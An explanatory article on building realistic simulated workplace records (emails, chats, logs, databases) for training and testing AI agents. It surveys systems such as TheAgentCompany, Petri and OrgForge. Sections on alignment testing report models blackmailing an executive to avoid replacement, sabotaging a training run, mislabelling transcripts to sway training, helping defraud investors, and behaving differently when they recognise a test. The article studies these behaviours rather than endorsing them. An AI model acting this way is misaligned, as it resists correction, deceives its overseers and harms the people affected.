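# Realistic Synthetic Workplace Data for Testing and Training AI Agents

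## What is a simulated workplace for AI agents, and why must its records be realistic?

A simulated workplace is a set of computer systems that imitates those of a company, including mailboxes, chat channels, shared drives and code repositories, so that an AI agent can do office work without affecting a real business. An AI agent is a language model that can act by using tools, which are commands such as "search the mailbox" or "open this file". The model picks a tool, the software around it runs the tool and returns the result, and the model picks again until it finishes the job or stops without finishing. The agent environment is everything the agent reaches through those tools, including files, applications and often simulated colleagues played by a second language model. The corpus is the emails, chats, documents, code and other records in the environment.

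Developers use agent environments for training and testing. In training, the agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model's internal weights to make high-scoring strategies more likely. An environment used this way is called a reinforcement-learning gym. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI. They report that the early gyms held mostly mathematics and coding problems, and that office work (expense reports, spreadsheets, customer records) has become a major area of growth. Many of these gyms run on clones of workplace applications such as Slack. One employee of a supplier estimated that demand for training was perhaps 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks.

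A capability test measures whether the agent can do the work, so the workplace records have to contain the evidence for the right answer. An alignment test measures what the agent does when it has the chance to misbehave, for instance by deceiving its user, leaking a confidential file or resisting a shutdown. Its records also have to contain the temptation to misbehave, and the whole scenario has to look like ordinary work.

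### TheAgentCompany

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software start-up and is the point of comparison for several later projects. The agent works on a sandboxed machine with a browser, a code editor and a Linux terminal. It can reach an intranet of four applications: GitLab for code and technical wiki pages, ownCloud for documents, Plane for tracking tasks and RocketChat for messages. Of the 175 tasks, 69 are in software engineering, 29 in human resources and 28 in project management. Most of the others are in administration, data science and finance.

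One finance task gives the flavour. The agent has to complete a section of a US tax form. It takes figures from the company's financial file and a spreadsheet of research wages, reads the form's instructions, and messages the finance director about two questions that the files leave ambiguous. Each task has checkpoints worth a few points each, and a short program usually checks them, though 51 tasks also call on a language model as judge. The score is

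0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0),

so an agent with four points out of eight gets 0.25.

The start-up's products are existing open-source projects (its graph database is JanusGraph and its streaming database is RisingWave), and some of the files on its intranet are real data from such projects. Co-authors with some experience of the relevant jobs curated the rest by hand. The agent has 17 simulated colleagues. Each has a written profile, called a persona, that gives a name, role, responsibilities and projects, and a language model answers in character when the agent writes to them.

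All this took 20 students, engineers and project managers more than two months and about 3,000 person-hours, or about 17 hours per task. Xu and colleagues warn that they chose the tasks largely by introspection, so the tasks may not match the work companies actually do.

*TheMCPCompany* (2025), which reuses the environment, rates it closer to real-world applications than other benchmarks of its time. Later environments have mainly added a company history that the tasks share, as well as events that keep arriving while the agent works.

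### Environments that a model improvises

TheAgentCompany's corpus exists before the agent starts work, whereas Petri, a tool for alignment tests that the AI developer Anthropic released in October 2025, needs no such corpus. A researcher writes a seed instruction, about a paragraph in plain language describing the situation and the behaviour of interest. A language model called the auditor then simulates everything around the model being tested, called the target. According to Anthropic, the auditor sets the target's system message (its standing instructions), invents tools for it, writes to it as a user, and makes up the result each time the target calls a tool. If the target searches its mailbox, the auditor writes the emails that the search returns. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. At the end, a third model, the judge, scores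 the transcript on traits such as deception or sycophancy.

Petri lets researchers try out a hypothesis with minutes of human effort. To build an alignment test by hand, they have to write the emails, documents and planted opportunities, set up the tools, run the model and read the transcripts. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed Petri's development to the non-profit Meridian Labs.

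The price is that nothing outside the auditor holds the facts. *OccuBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that also relies on a language model as environment, sets the idea out as a function:

(next state, observation) = f(current state, agent's action; configuration).

The configuration contains the rules, the list of tools and a structured starting state, such as a hotel's room inventory. Once the simulation starts, the state exists only in the text that the simulating model has in view. A file improvised on Monday is the same on Tuesday only if the model reproduces it faithfully, whereas a file server reads the same file from disk each time. A prepared corpus also gives every agent identical documents, which makes comparisons between models cleaner, and its makers can inspect it beforehand.

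One compromise is *Dish*, an add-on to Petri that runs the target inside the real software programmers use it in, with that software's own system prompt and tools. The auditor plays only the human user.

### What goes wrong when the model notices

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested or is deployed for real work, and finds that frontier models perform well above chance at this. The paper distinguishes this ability from a model's propensity to wonder whether it is being tested and act on its conclusion.

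A test is useful because it predicts how a model will behave elsewhere, and evaluation awareness can make that prediction wrong in either direction. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason, so the test overstates its safety. It may also misbehave because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences, in which case the test understates its safety. Evaluation awareness can also distort capability tests, since a model may underperform on purpose or exploit what it knows about how such tests work.

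The best-known dispute over realism concerns Anthropic's agentic misalignment experiments of 2025. In one of them, the model played "Alex", an email agent at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Alex learned from the company's emails that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Models from several developers resorted to blackmail. Other scenarios in the series produced corporate espionage and conduct that would have led to a death. Critics complained, among other things, that the mailbox held very few emails besides the incriminating ones. Nearly everything in it related to the plot, unlike in a real mailbox. Defenders replied that the experiments were meant to show that such behavior was possible. They argued that safety training should prevent blackmail even in a contrived setting, so finding a single setting where it fails is informative.

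That reply seems right, but it does not address how likely such behaviour is in ordinary use, which is the question most people took from the headlines. The thin mailbox matters a good deal to that question.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) followed up with four new cases, most of them run with Petri: a model that secretly disabled part of a training run it objected to, models that helped a founder mislead his investors, models that mislabelled transcripts to influence later training, and a model that coached an employee towards disclosing confidential information. For their main examples, they chose transcripts in which the target model never mentions a test, but they say this is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. They also cite a finding that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of evaluation awareness in the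 original blackmail scenario raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. At least some of that model's good conduct there therefore depended on recognising the scenario as a test.

Other evidence suggests a weaker link. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on what they do. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. These results are compatible with the blackmail result if what a model writes about tests is a poor guide to what drives its behaviour. In that case, discarding the transcripts in which the model voices a suspicion would probably not solve the problem. The same paper reports that, in at least one case, an outside evaluator declined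 to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

More realistic records can remove only some of the clues that an agent is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates clues that come from the task from clues that come from the environment. A task that gives an agent unusual authority, secret information and contradictory goals looks suspicious however realistic the mailbox is, and the test often needs those conditions. Inconsistent tool results, implausible users and obviously planted bait are avoidable, as are most clues in the corpus.

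Realistic records also matter for training, even if the agent never suspects that the workplace is simulated. An agent learns whatever earns reward in training, including behavior that works only because of flaws in the simulation. If the drive contains only the spreadsheet that the task requires, the agent gets no practice at choosing between spreadsheets.

### Four demands on a corpus

"Realistic" covers several properties, and a corpus can have some of them without the others.

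Each record should look like something a person in that job would have produced, with a believable name, date, format and tone. When Anthropic revised its seed instructions, it added specific and varied names and places, because an auditor with too little background tended to fill in the gaps unrealistically.

**Volume.** There has to be enough irrelevant material that the relevant item does not stand out. The Summit Bridge mailbox lacked this. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) generates the contents of whole office computers, which start with an average of about 112 files and have about 197 after a simulated month of work. Volume also makes results harder to interpret, because a low rate of misconduct can partly reflect a failure to notice the opportunity. When Anthropic moved the planted opportunities in its Petri scenarios to later points and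 surrounded them with mundane content, several models showed less unprompted initiative, probably because some missed the opportunities.

**A simulated company needs a history that predates the task.** Real companies have old decisions, abandoned projects and past arguments, and much of office work consists of finding out about them. The main objection in *WorkWorlds* (2026) to TheAgentCompany and a similar environment is that each task creates or resets its own surroundings, and the company contains only the systems and data that the tasks need, with no record of past operations. Language models do not invent a past unless prompted. In *OrgForge*, a program that simulates a company to generate its records, Flynt (2026) has to tell the model in every planning prompt that the first simulated day is only the first day anyone observes the company, and that years of code and established processes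 already exist. Otherwise the model writes documents as if the company had just been founded. New events should also occur during the task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sends new emails and chat messages while the agent works, to test whether it notices them and revises earlier decisions.

Records of the same event should be consistent across documents. An outage should appear with the same times and cause in the chat thread, the repair ticket, the later report and the customer's invoice. If the records disagree, a test can mark a correct answer wrong, and Flynt adds that training can reinforce the error. In one TheAgentCompany run, for example, a simulated colleague named Alex advises the agent to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi, "on our frontend team", but the company's staff list has Chen Xinyi as human resources manager. Xu and colleagues include the exchange for a different reason, to show that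 the agent failed to follow the advice, and they report that simulated colleagues rarely made errors.

In the fraud case from the 2026 follow-up, a founder asks the agent to tell investors that $180,000 remains to distribute. A spreadsheet lists two bank accounts that together hold $217,342, and a $35,000 payment to the founder. An investor writes in an email that he remembers about $215,000. The agent can detect the fraud only because the numbers in the spreadsheet and the email are consistent. If the investor had remembered $300,000, an attentive model would have had reason to suspect that the test was badly made.

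### Invented, real and mixed records

Real records come from a company that did the work, through either a public release or a purchase of its archive. They already contain a history, plenty of dull material, and contradictions that real people produced. They also contain private information, so someone must first de-identify them by removing or replacing the details that identify people, which can damage the links between documents. *MiniCorp* (2026), a simulator of a company that agents run, describes long-running company data as scarce, costly and often incomplete, and adds that an archive records only what happened. A researcher therefore cannot use an archive to find out what an agent would have done if a customer had complained a week earlier.

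Mixed corpora add invented material to a real base. TheAgentCompany, for example, adds invented staff and finances to real open-source code. Using public code avoided the privacy problem but limited the real material to the kind of work people do in public. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents did worse on administrative and financial tasks partly because companies keep data from such work private, which makes it hard for developers to train on.

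Fully invented records, or synthetic data, avoid exposing any real employee and can depict any company at any date. A language model can write a single document well enough in seconds, but the volume, the history and, above all, the consistency between documents have to come from another source. *AutoBuddy* (2026) takes them from a dated record of events in a simulated organisation, which it turns into mail, chats, calendars and files, with a list of who may see what.

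## How can thousands of invented documents tell one consistent story?

Suppose Redis, a fast data store behind many web applications, fails at a fictional company on Monday morning and comes back late on Wednesday. The chat alert, the support ticket, the report on the causes and the credit on the customer's invoice all have to fit those dates. If the report gave Tuesday as the recovery date, the invoice would seem to credit the customer for one day too many.

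A language model that writes these documents in separate requests has to invent whatever each request leaves open, and it will probably invent it differently each time. Showing the model its earlier documents helps keep names the same, but if it invents the cause of an event in the first document, it repeats that cause in the later ones. An archive of thousands of documents also soon becomes too long for a model to read at once.

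Models also repeat themselves when given too little information. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) had a model write 100 documents for an invented company from only a company overview. A second model judged that over 40% of the documents were very similar to another in the set. The rate varied with the model and its settings, but such similar documents were always common.

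The usual solution is to settle the facts somewhere outside the prose and only then have a model write them up.

### A log that the model cannot edit

In OrgForge, an ordinary program runs the simulated company, while language models make suggestions and write text. Flynt defines the system as a tuple, M = (S, P, V, E):

- S is the current state of the company, including open incidents and tickets, each engineer's stress, team morale (from 0 to 1) and the health of the computer systems (from 0 to 100).
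- P stands for the planners, which are language models that each play a department. They read the state and the history and propose events in a fixed format, but they cannot change either.
- V is the validator, a function that takes a proposed event, the state and the history, and returns 1 to admit the event or 0 to reject it.
- E is the event log. The program adds an entry for every significant action and never alters an old one.

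Each simulated day starts with the planners. Engineering proposes first, and the other departments respond to its plan. The validator then runs five checks. Everyone named in a proposal must be on the staff list or the list of outside contacts. An unfamiliar type of event passes only if it would produce a familiar type of document. The company cannot celebrate while system health is below 40, some events need a minimum gap between them, and managers may step in to raise morale only when it is 0.6 or lower. These checks catch absurd proposals, but a proposal can pass all five and still be something no real department would do.

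Once the validator accepts an event, the program chooses the facts and puts them in the writing model's prompt. For a ticket comment, these include the ticket's number, title, status and recent comments. The model returns text and a few structured fields, and the program reads only the fields. If a code review sounds enthusiastic but its verdict field is "changes requested", the program sends the code back for changes. The program also writes the log entry from its own facts, so a mistake in the prose cannot affect later events.

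This protects the log better than it protects the documents. In the code-review example, the archive now contains a very positive review of a change that the reviewer rejected.

The program also decides how much each person can do. An engineer's capacity for the day is

C starts at 6.0 and has a minimum of 1.5. Being on call lowers it by 1.5. Stress above 80 lowers it by 2.0, and stress above 60 but not above 80 lowers it by 1.0.

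An engineer who is on call to respond to failures that day and has a stress level of 85 has a capacity of 6.0 − 1.5 − 2.0 = 2.5, compared with 6.0 for a relaxed colleague who is not on call. (The floor of 1.5 has no effect, because the rest of the formula never produces a value below 2.5.) The program applies these limits when it assigns tickets, so no model has to keep track of the engineer's stress or on-call duty.

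A second formula tracks how close two people are:

tie tomorrow = max(0.5, 0.97 × tie today + boost for today's contact).

Colleagues in the same department start with a tie strength of 10.5. After 30 days without contact, it decays to 10.5 × 0.97³⁰, or about 4.2. Working on an incident together adds 4.0, and a chat adds 1.5. The ties determine who hears about a problem, because the program escalates an incident along the shortest path through the company, where the length of each step is 1 divided by the strength of the tie. After 30 days without contact, the step between the two colleagues is about two and a half times as long as before. The constants appear to be design choices, not measurements from a real firm.

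The program gives each employee a clock to keep the timestamps in order. When several people take part in an exchange, it first moves their clocks forward to the latest time among them, so nobody replies to a message before its author has sent it.

### One outage, from alert to invoice

Flynt works through a Redis outage like the one above. At 09:15 on day 8, the log records the failure, and system health drops from 85 to 42. The program looks up which customers depend on Redis, finds Acme Corp and raises its support ticket to urgent at 09:18. Two minutes later it marks Acme's contract renewal as at risk, because system health is below 60. Acme's complaint arrives at 11:42. The engineers fix the fault at 23:32 on day 10, after 62.3 hours.

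Acme pays $5,000 a month, and its contract returns 2% of that for each calendar day of an outage after the first. The outage touched three calendar days, so the credit is

$5,000 × 0.02 × (3 − 1) = $200.

An agent can't explain the $200 from any single document, because the amount appears in the invoice and the cause in the engineers' report. The log records the whole chain of events under one incident number, so a grader can check the agent's explanation against it.

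The same lookup also makes a customer's silence informative. A customer that uses only Kafka and PostgreSQL, two other data systems, has no reason to complain about Redis, so OrgForge generates no complaint from it. If a model had written the archive freely, nobody could tell whether a complaint was missing because the customer was content or because the model left it out. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for grading agents, uses a similar idea. Its test company has 72 actors and a log of 22,530 events over 60 days. The configuration declares the causal links and the meaningful silences in advance, and 39 of the 96 test questions are about silence.

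OrgForge's 60-day reference run has 41 employees and 16,792 log entries, about a third of them routine readings from system monitors. It produced 4,788 documents and other records, including 3,158 chat threads, 552 emails and 328 tickets. In the run's backstory, one employee left 639 days before the first simulated day, and nobody has taken over that person's systems since.

A second run with the same settings and random seed would have the same departures, incidents and customer complaints. The planners might fill the days differently, and the wording of every document would change. Flynt therefore advises writing test questions only about what stays the same.

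### How much does the log help?

To find out, Flynt compared three ways of documenting ten incidents. One was the full OrgForge simulation. In the "chained" baseline, a model wrote five documents from a short brief, with all its earlier documents in view. In the "parallel" baseline, it wrote each of the five from the brief alone. The main measure was

fidelity = 0.35 × entity recall + 0.45 × entailment + 0.20 × numerical consistency.

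Entity recall is the share of recorded people and identifiers that the text mentions. Entailment is a language model's estimate of whether the text supports the recorded facts. Numerical consistency measures whether the figures match.

OrgForge scored 0.9962 for fidelity, compared with 0.5396 for the chained baseline and 0.5315 for the parallel baseline. Chaining raised the score for agreement between documents on the names of people, components and tickets from 0.6469 to 0.8498, but it made almost no difference to fidelity. Flynt calls this pattern "consistent hallucination" because the documents agree with one another but are wrong.

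The diagnosis is more convincing than the size of the gain. Flynt scored OrgForge's documents against the log entry for the start of the incident and the baselines' documents against their brief, so one set of facts may have been easier to reproduce. A model with the brief in its prompt also scored only about 0.54 against that brief, which is odd, and Flynt breaks the score into its three parts only for OrgForge. In that breakdown, a figure counts as consistent if it is within 15% of the true one, so a report that gave the 62-hour outage as 70 hours would pass.

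The agreement scores for names are not comparable either, because the baseline scores measure the overlap between pairs of documents, while OrgForge's scores measure how many names in the text match the log. Flynt argues that OrgForge had the harder task, with about 20 documents per incident against five, but that argument holds only if both are scored with the same measure. A fairer baseline would put the exact log facts into every prompt and leave out the simulation. Without that baseline, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of simulating a company from the benefit of repeating the facts in every prompt.

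### Events that change tables and memos together

Somebody had to program OrgForge's rules, which are specific to the kind of company it simulates. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a Google project, has a language model propose the rules instead. The user describes a business in a few sentences and picks some complications, such as a database whose structure changes halfway through. The model then proposes types of event, which the user can edit before SynthCorp compiles each one into a small program.

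These programs can use only twelve basic operations, such as creating a table, inserting rows or writing a document. Each operation declares what it reads and changes, so a compiler can check before anything runs that a report uses only tables that an event has created. A scheduler then places the events on a calendar and moves any that would break the required order.

In one example, a coffee shop's sales table and memos agree because the same events produce both. On day 3, the shop starts recording customers' choice of milk. This event freezes a copy of the old sales table, adds a milk column to the current one, leaves that column empty for earlier sales, and produces a memo about the new menu. On day 10, another event introduces free drinks for staff, which then appear in the sales table at $0, and produces a second memo explaining them. An analyst who wants the average price of an oat-milk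 coffee has to find both memos.

SynthCorp logs every operation and hides the log from the agent under test. The log helped expose an error in the answer key for the largest simulated business, a coffee chain with about 1,000 operational tables. The agent had to count the loyalty-scheme members who had Bronze status on 21 August, but an event on 26 August had overwritten the status column. The first draft of the answer key used the current column and gave 880, and Claude Opus 5.5 made the same mistake in all 12 of its runs. The log revealed the overwrite, and a table of past statuses gave the correct figure, 826.

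Zhang and colleagues also report how often their system contradicts itself, a kind of figure that OrgForge's evaluation lacks. A language-model judge found that 3.6% of operations in the six smaller businesses and 7.1% in the largest broke their specification. In most of these, a document gave figures, codes or descriptions that conflicted with the database. Many operations produce no text, so the error rate among documents is probably higher.

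Some errors came from the events themselves. In a simulated bank, balances failed to add up on about 8% of account-days because the monthly payroll read balances from a table that lagged behind the ledger. A log would record such a mistake but not prevent it.

### Fixing the answers before writing the emails

The WinSyn pipeline from Microsoft Research plans the whole project before generating the documents (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy et al., *WINSYN*, 2026). The researchers considered giving simulated employees goals and letting them write to one another, but decided against it because such exchanges tend to wander and nobody would know the correct answers to questions about them.

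It begins with a short account of a project, such as a post from a company's engineering blog or a list of changes to a program. From this, a language model invents a company with 20 to 25 employees, then 5 to 10 large pieces of work, each with 5 to 10 tasks. Every task lists the tasks it depends on. For each task and working day, the model writes a diary entry with what each person did, what held them up and who solved the problem. These diaries serve the same purpose as OrgForge's log, except that a language model writes them.

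The model next writes questions and answers from the diaries. The pipeline locks the answers before generating the emails, which may add any detail that leaves the answers true. This order helps because checking a new email against a short list of answers is much easier than working out the answers from a finished mailbox.

After most stages, one prompt has a language model criticise the result, a check accepts or rejects it, and another prompt has a model revise it, up to a set number of attempts. Some checks need only a simple program. For example, each task lists the files it will produce, so a program can find a later task that depends on a file nobody made. A typical error, which Sutradhar and colleagues call a future leak, is a description of work that mentions something that has not happened yet. They report that even the best models made such errors despite many revisions of the instructions.

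The four datasets are coherent but small, with 127 to 181 emails each over 100 to 117 days. In the smallest, a team of 22 people sends little more than one email a day in total. The pipeline writes one thread per task and skips days on which the diary has no progress notes, problems or collaboration. As a result, almost every project email has a purpose, which is probably not true of most people's inboxes. WinSyn later adds out-of-office replies, maintenance notices and messages from unrelated teams, but Sutradhar and colleagues did not measure how closely the result resembles real company email.

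### Databases that agree with each other

Much office work involves records with fixed fields, such as those for customers, orders and support cases. The structure of the database can help keep these records consistent. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the business-software company Salesforce, combines the database designs of three Salesforce products into 25 linked types of record. It contains 29,101 generated records for a company that sells to businesses and 54,569 for one that sells to consumers.

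Salesforce's *eVerse* describes the procedure used by the data generator that grew out of this research. The program first checks that record types don't depend on each other in a circle. It then sorts the types so that it creates parents before their children, such as customers before their complaints. Some children must exist for every parent. For example, each product needs an entry in each price list, so the program loops through all the combinations. Other children are optional, since not every customer complains, so the program creates them for only a sample of parents. A language model fills in the fields, and the program removes near-duplicates and checks each record against its parents and their parents.

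Hidden variables, of which CRMArena-Pro uses 21, create patterns that the links alone would not. Salesforce gives the example of a medical database in which the severity of a patient's illness influences their visits, insurance claims and choice of doctor. Without that variable, each record might look reasonable on its own while the sickest patients made the smallest claims.

This method ensures that each complaint belongs to a customer who exists in the data, but it does less to keep free text consistent. For example, a call transcript and a later email could give different reasons for a cancelled order. Preventing this depends on the writing model and on later checks, some of which also rely on a language model's judgement.

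The software company Eon avoids that risk by generating the main company records without language models. In *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026) create a whole company from a short specification and a random seed, and present it through imitations of 66 business products. Each imitation rebuilds the same company from the same seed, without exchanging data with the others, and shows the part that its product would store. For example, a sales call appears with a full transcript in the call recorder and as a logged activity in the customer database.

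The drawback is that the writing comes from templates and is repetitive. In an early version, one large company had 74,167 lines of call transcript built from only 42 sentences. The revised version has 19,794 distinct lines, but the most common one still appears 631 times.

Consistent records can still produce an unfair test if the agent can't see the facts it needs. In *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) found that one of their questions required matching calls to customer contacts through an internal number. The match was correct in the underlying data, but the call system never showed that number to the agent. They now read back every fact they audit through the same tools the agent uses.

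### Consistency costs context

None of the prose-writing systems above has produced an archive the size of a large company's. Sun and colleagues generated about 500,000 documents for a fictional AI company, Redwood Inference, but had to limit how much consistency they enforced to reach that number.

For a core set of projects, with around 100 documents each, the writing model had a list of the project's other documents and could open the ones that already existed, so it could refer to the right meeting or ticket. Giving every document this much context would have cost too much. For the rest, the researchers split each source, such as chat or email, into narrower and narrower topics until each had at most 500 documents. They gave the model the company overview, its main initiatives, a guide to the format and the names of the files in the topic. This ended the runaway repetition of the 100-document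 experiment, but the model had no staff directory, and many documents mention colleagues who do not exist.

Sun and colleagues consider this harmless for their benchmark, because the questions that involve people or several documents draw only on the core. That seems right when the questions are fixed, but an agent in an open-ended alignment test can look anywhere. If it looks up the author of a suspicious message, it may find that the company never employed that person.

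### Real archives are wrong in more interesting ways

Documents can match a log of invented facts and still describe a company unlike any real one. For instance, SynthCorp by default picks customers' accounts evenly, whereas real businesses usually have a few very active customers and many quiet ones. Zhang and colleagues accept this lack of realism because they want to test whether agents can find the right tables and rules, and they consider the values in the tables much less important.

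Real archives also contain contradictions, and most of these systems add flaws on purpose. Gruenbaum and colleagues plant duplicates, empty fields and inconsistent spellings in 3% of records. Sun and colleagues misfile documents and add near-copies with some facts changed. In OrgForge, nobody acts on about 15% of customer emails, and roughly 70% of decisions made in video meetings appear only in the transcript.

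Such flaws are useful, but they are tidier than real ones. WinSyn includes threads where a colleague corrects someone's mistake, and the correction always matches the official answer. In a real company, two departments may use different sales figures for years without either noticing, and the person who could have resolved the difference may have left.

Much of the mess in real records comes from people writing before they know the facts. During an outage, engineers suggest causes that turn out to be wrong, and customers complain about symptoms. OrgForge's log records the true cause of the Redis failure at 09:15, the minute the incident opens. Its prompts for messages involving outside contacts also include that cause, although a customer who complains at 11:42 would normally know only that the service was down. To produce honest mistakes, a simulator would have to track what each person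 believes at each moment as well as what has happened.

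## Can simulated employees produce a believable communication history?

Giving every simulated employee a separate memory is one way to track what each person believes. In a persona-driven simulation, the personas also cover habits, goals and relationships. A language model plays all the employees over a series of simulated days, in which they plan their work, hold meetings and send one another the messages that make up the corpus.

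### One day in a team of five

Suppose a small software company plans to launch a new billing page on Tuesday. The team is Priya (product manager), Tom (engineer), Omar (tester), Lena (designer), and Ruth (head of customer support). On Monday the shared calendar shows a launch review at 10:00.

Before work starts, the model writes a schedule for each person from their persona, their calendar and the relevant parts of their memory. According to his memory, Tom noticed on Friday that the page charges Canadian customers the wrong tax, but he told nobody. Lena has a dentist's appointment until noon, so she misses the review.

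The model generates the meeting one turn at a time, and the prompt for each turn contains only what the speaker knows. Omar says that his tests passed. Tom belatedly brings up the tax fault, and Priya moves the launch to Thursday. The simulator adds the meeting to four employees' memories and revises their schedules.

At 10:50 Priya emails the team the new date without giving a reason. Lena reads the email after lunch and asks whether Tuesday's announcement to customers will still go out. Priya forwards the question to Ruth, who is busy with an urgent complaint and never answers. The day's record consists of a calendar entry and these three emails.

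Lena asks her question because she missed the meeting. A single model writing the whole thread from a summary of the day would probably have written her as if she already knew about the tax fault.

### From word lists to a simulated village

Early simulators could produce plausible behaviour but not plausible text. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer (2013) describe data they made for a US defence research programme on insider threats, meaning employees who abuse their access. Their generator used several linked models to produce 500 days of computer activity logs for a large organisation. One model was a graph of who knew whom through departments, projects and friendships. Others covered each person's interests, personality, job satisfaction and use of computers and files. Because the models were linked, layoffs made the remaining colleagues less satisfied, and dissatisfied employees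 became less punctual.

The first version filled each email with words from Wikipedia articles on the chosen topics, and a later one used whole sentences. Neither was good enough for the more sophisticated text analysis that other teams in the programme wanted to test. The data was also much cleaner than the real data the programme eventually used, even though Glasser and Lindauer had planted inconsistencies. They concluded that synthetic data is realistic only in the respects that someone has defined and measured. Realistic features can also be hard to combine. Their friendship network followed three statistical laws known from real social networks, but it stopped following them once they added reporting lines and project teams.

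Language models supplied the missing text. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, simulated 25 inhabitants of a village called Smallville for two days. Each character has a timestamped list of everything it has observed. Before a character acts, the program ranks these memories by

score = recency + importance + relevance,

with each part scaled to between 0 and 1. Recency falls by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the program last retrieved the memory. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory forms (cleaning a room got 2, asking someone on a date got 8). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The top memories go into the prompt.

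Two further steps, reflection and planning, keep the characters coherent. The model reflects when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. It draws general conclusions from those events and stores them as new memories. The model also plans each day in five to eight parts, then divides them into chunks of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, a character might have lunch at 12:00, at 12:30 and again at 1:00.

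In a test of the design, 100 people ranked the characters' interview answers. The full system was rated 29.89 on a scale similar to chess ratings. The rating fell to 26.88 without reflection, 25.64 without reflection or planning, and 21.21 with no memory at all. Crowdworkers who answered in character were rated 22.95. Each part evidently helps, but a character that is convincing in an interview can still produce an odd collection of emails.

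### Simulated firms and simulated people

*Chimera* (Yu, Ma et al., 2025) applied the method to offices by simulating a game developer, a financial firm and a medical institution, each with 20 employees, for a month. Every simulated employee has a separate virtual computer and a daily schedule that changes after conversations with colleagues. The dataset has about 25 billion log entries, but over 90% are network packets and low-level system records that no employee wrote.

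Five security experts rated the realism of 100 entries from each of three datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. Chimera's data averaged 4.20, logs of real students in a security competition averaged 4.25, and the public dataset from Glasser and Lindauer's work averaged 1.78. The students' messages were hard to read because random codes had replaced names and other details, so Chimera's near-tie with them is less impressive. The experts also saw only short extracts, so their ratings don't measure whether a month of email is coherent.

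Yu and colleagues also ran the technology company with three different models and the same prompts. How much employees communicate is a basic fact about a company, and here it depended mostly on the model. Employees simulated with OpenAI's model had 2,829 internal communications, compared with 390 for DeepSeek's and 349 for Google's. Those simulated with DeepSeek's model kept revising documents without reaching agreement, and their working day ended at 22:47 on average.

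*PersonaTrace* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) simulates the records of individuals. The system samples a person's basic details from US census statistics and has a model add a job, routines, family, friends and coworkers. It then invents events and splits them into smaller ones until there are around 300 per person. For example, a conference leads to a flight booking, which leads to a confirmation and a boarding pass. Each event becomes an email, text message, calendar entry or similar record, and three critic prompts are used to check it. The friends and coworkers are only entries in the profile, so the people at the other end of a thread have no memories or goals of their own.

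A language-model judge gave these emails 4.79 out of 5, compared with 4.07 for real emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. However, the judge scored tone, fluency, coherence, informativeness and engagement, so a high score means that the emails are well written, which many real emails are not. The synthetic emails looked less realistic when compared with a private collection of real email. Even without spam, the real emails were about four times as long and had 7.7 links each on average, compared with 0.25 in the synthetic ones. The synthetic records were still useful for training, because a small model fine-tuned on them answered questions about Enron emails better than versions fine-tuned on four other synthetic datasets.

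A newer system, *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), doesn't simulate employees' minds. It generates companies with thousands of employees to test agents that investigate cyberattacks. A language model writes a catalogue of email scenarios in advance, with roles, subjects, texts and time offsets. Statistical rules then determine who does what and when. For example, 60% of recipients are in the sender's department, 30% in an adjacent one and 10% anywhere. This method is good for generating a lot of data, but the employees can't misunderstand a colleague or remember a broken promise.

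### What real mailboxes look like

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen et al., 2026) compared simulated emails with two real collections. One contains about 34,000 emails among 149 Enron employees, and the other contains 165,000 from 1,104 participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet.

Most pairs of people in these networks never write to each other. At Enron, about 3% of the possible sender–recipient pairs were ever in use, and the recipient also wrote to the sender in only 30% of those. Email comes in bursts. Miao and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the gaps between emails at Enron was roughly five times the average gap. Only 7% of Enron's email went out at weekends, compared with 27% in the volunteer-heavy standards community.

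They also counted short sequences of messages, such as A writing to B and B writing to A within two hours, or B writing to C within eight hours of hearing from A. These can look like a quick reply and a forwarded message, but either could be a coincidence, so the comparison measures reply delays and forwarded chains only indirectly.

Each agent had a professional profile and 32 days of the real person's email. Every three hours, the program activated all the agents, and each could reply, start a conversation or do nothing. Over eight simulated days, email activity in the Enron network died down. The agents answered the emails they received but started too few new conversations, because the simulation had no events outside the mailbox, and such events are usually what prompt people to write.

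Miao and colleagues solved this by replaying the real messages of the 10% of employees with the most contacts. This kept the conversation going, but the other agents wrote too much. An invented company has no real messages to replay, so its designers would need invented events, which an event log like Flynt's can supply.

Timing was the other problem. When the agents chose when to check their mail next, the daily rhythm was still wrong. Sampling from each person's usual hours improved the daily rhythm but lost the weekend, because the method treated Saturday like any other day. The best results came from a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which one event makes another more likely for a while. The rate at which person i becomes active at time t is

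λᵢ(t) = μᵢ(t) + Σ αᵢ β e^(−β(t − tₖ)),

where μᵢ(t) is the person's usual rate for that hour of the week and the sum runs over their own earlier messages, sent at times tₖ. Each message raises the rate by αᵢβ, and the effect then fades at a speed set by β. Someone who has just sent an email is therefore likely to send another soon, which produces bursts.

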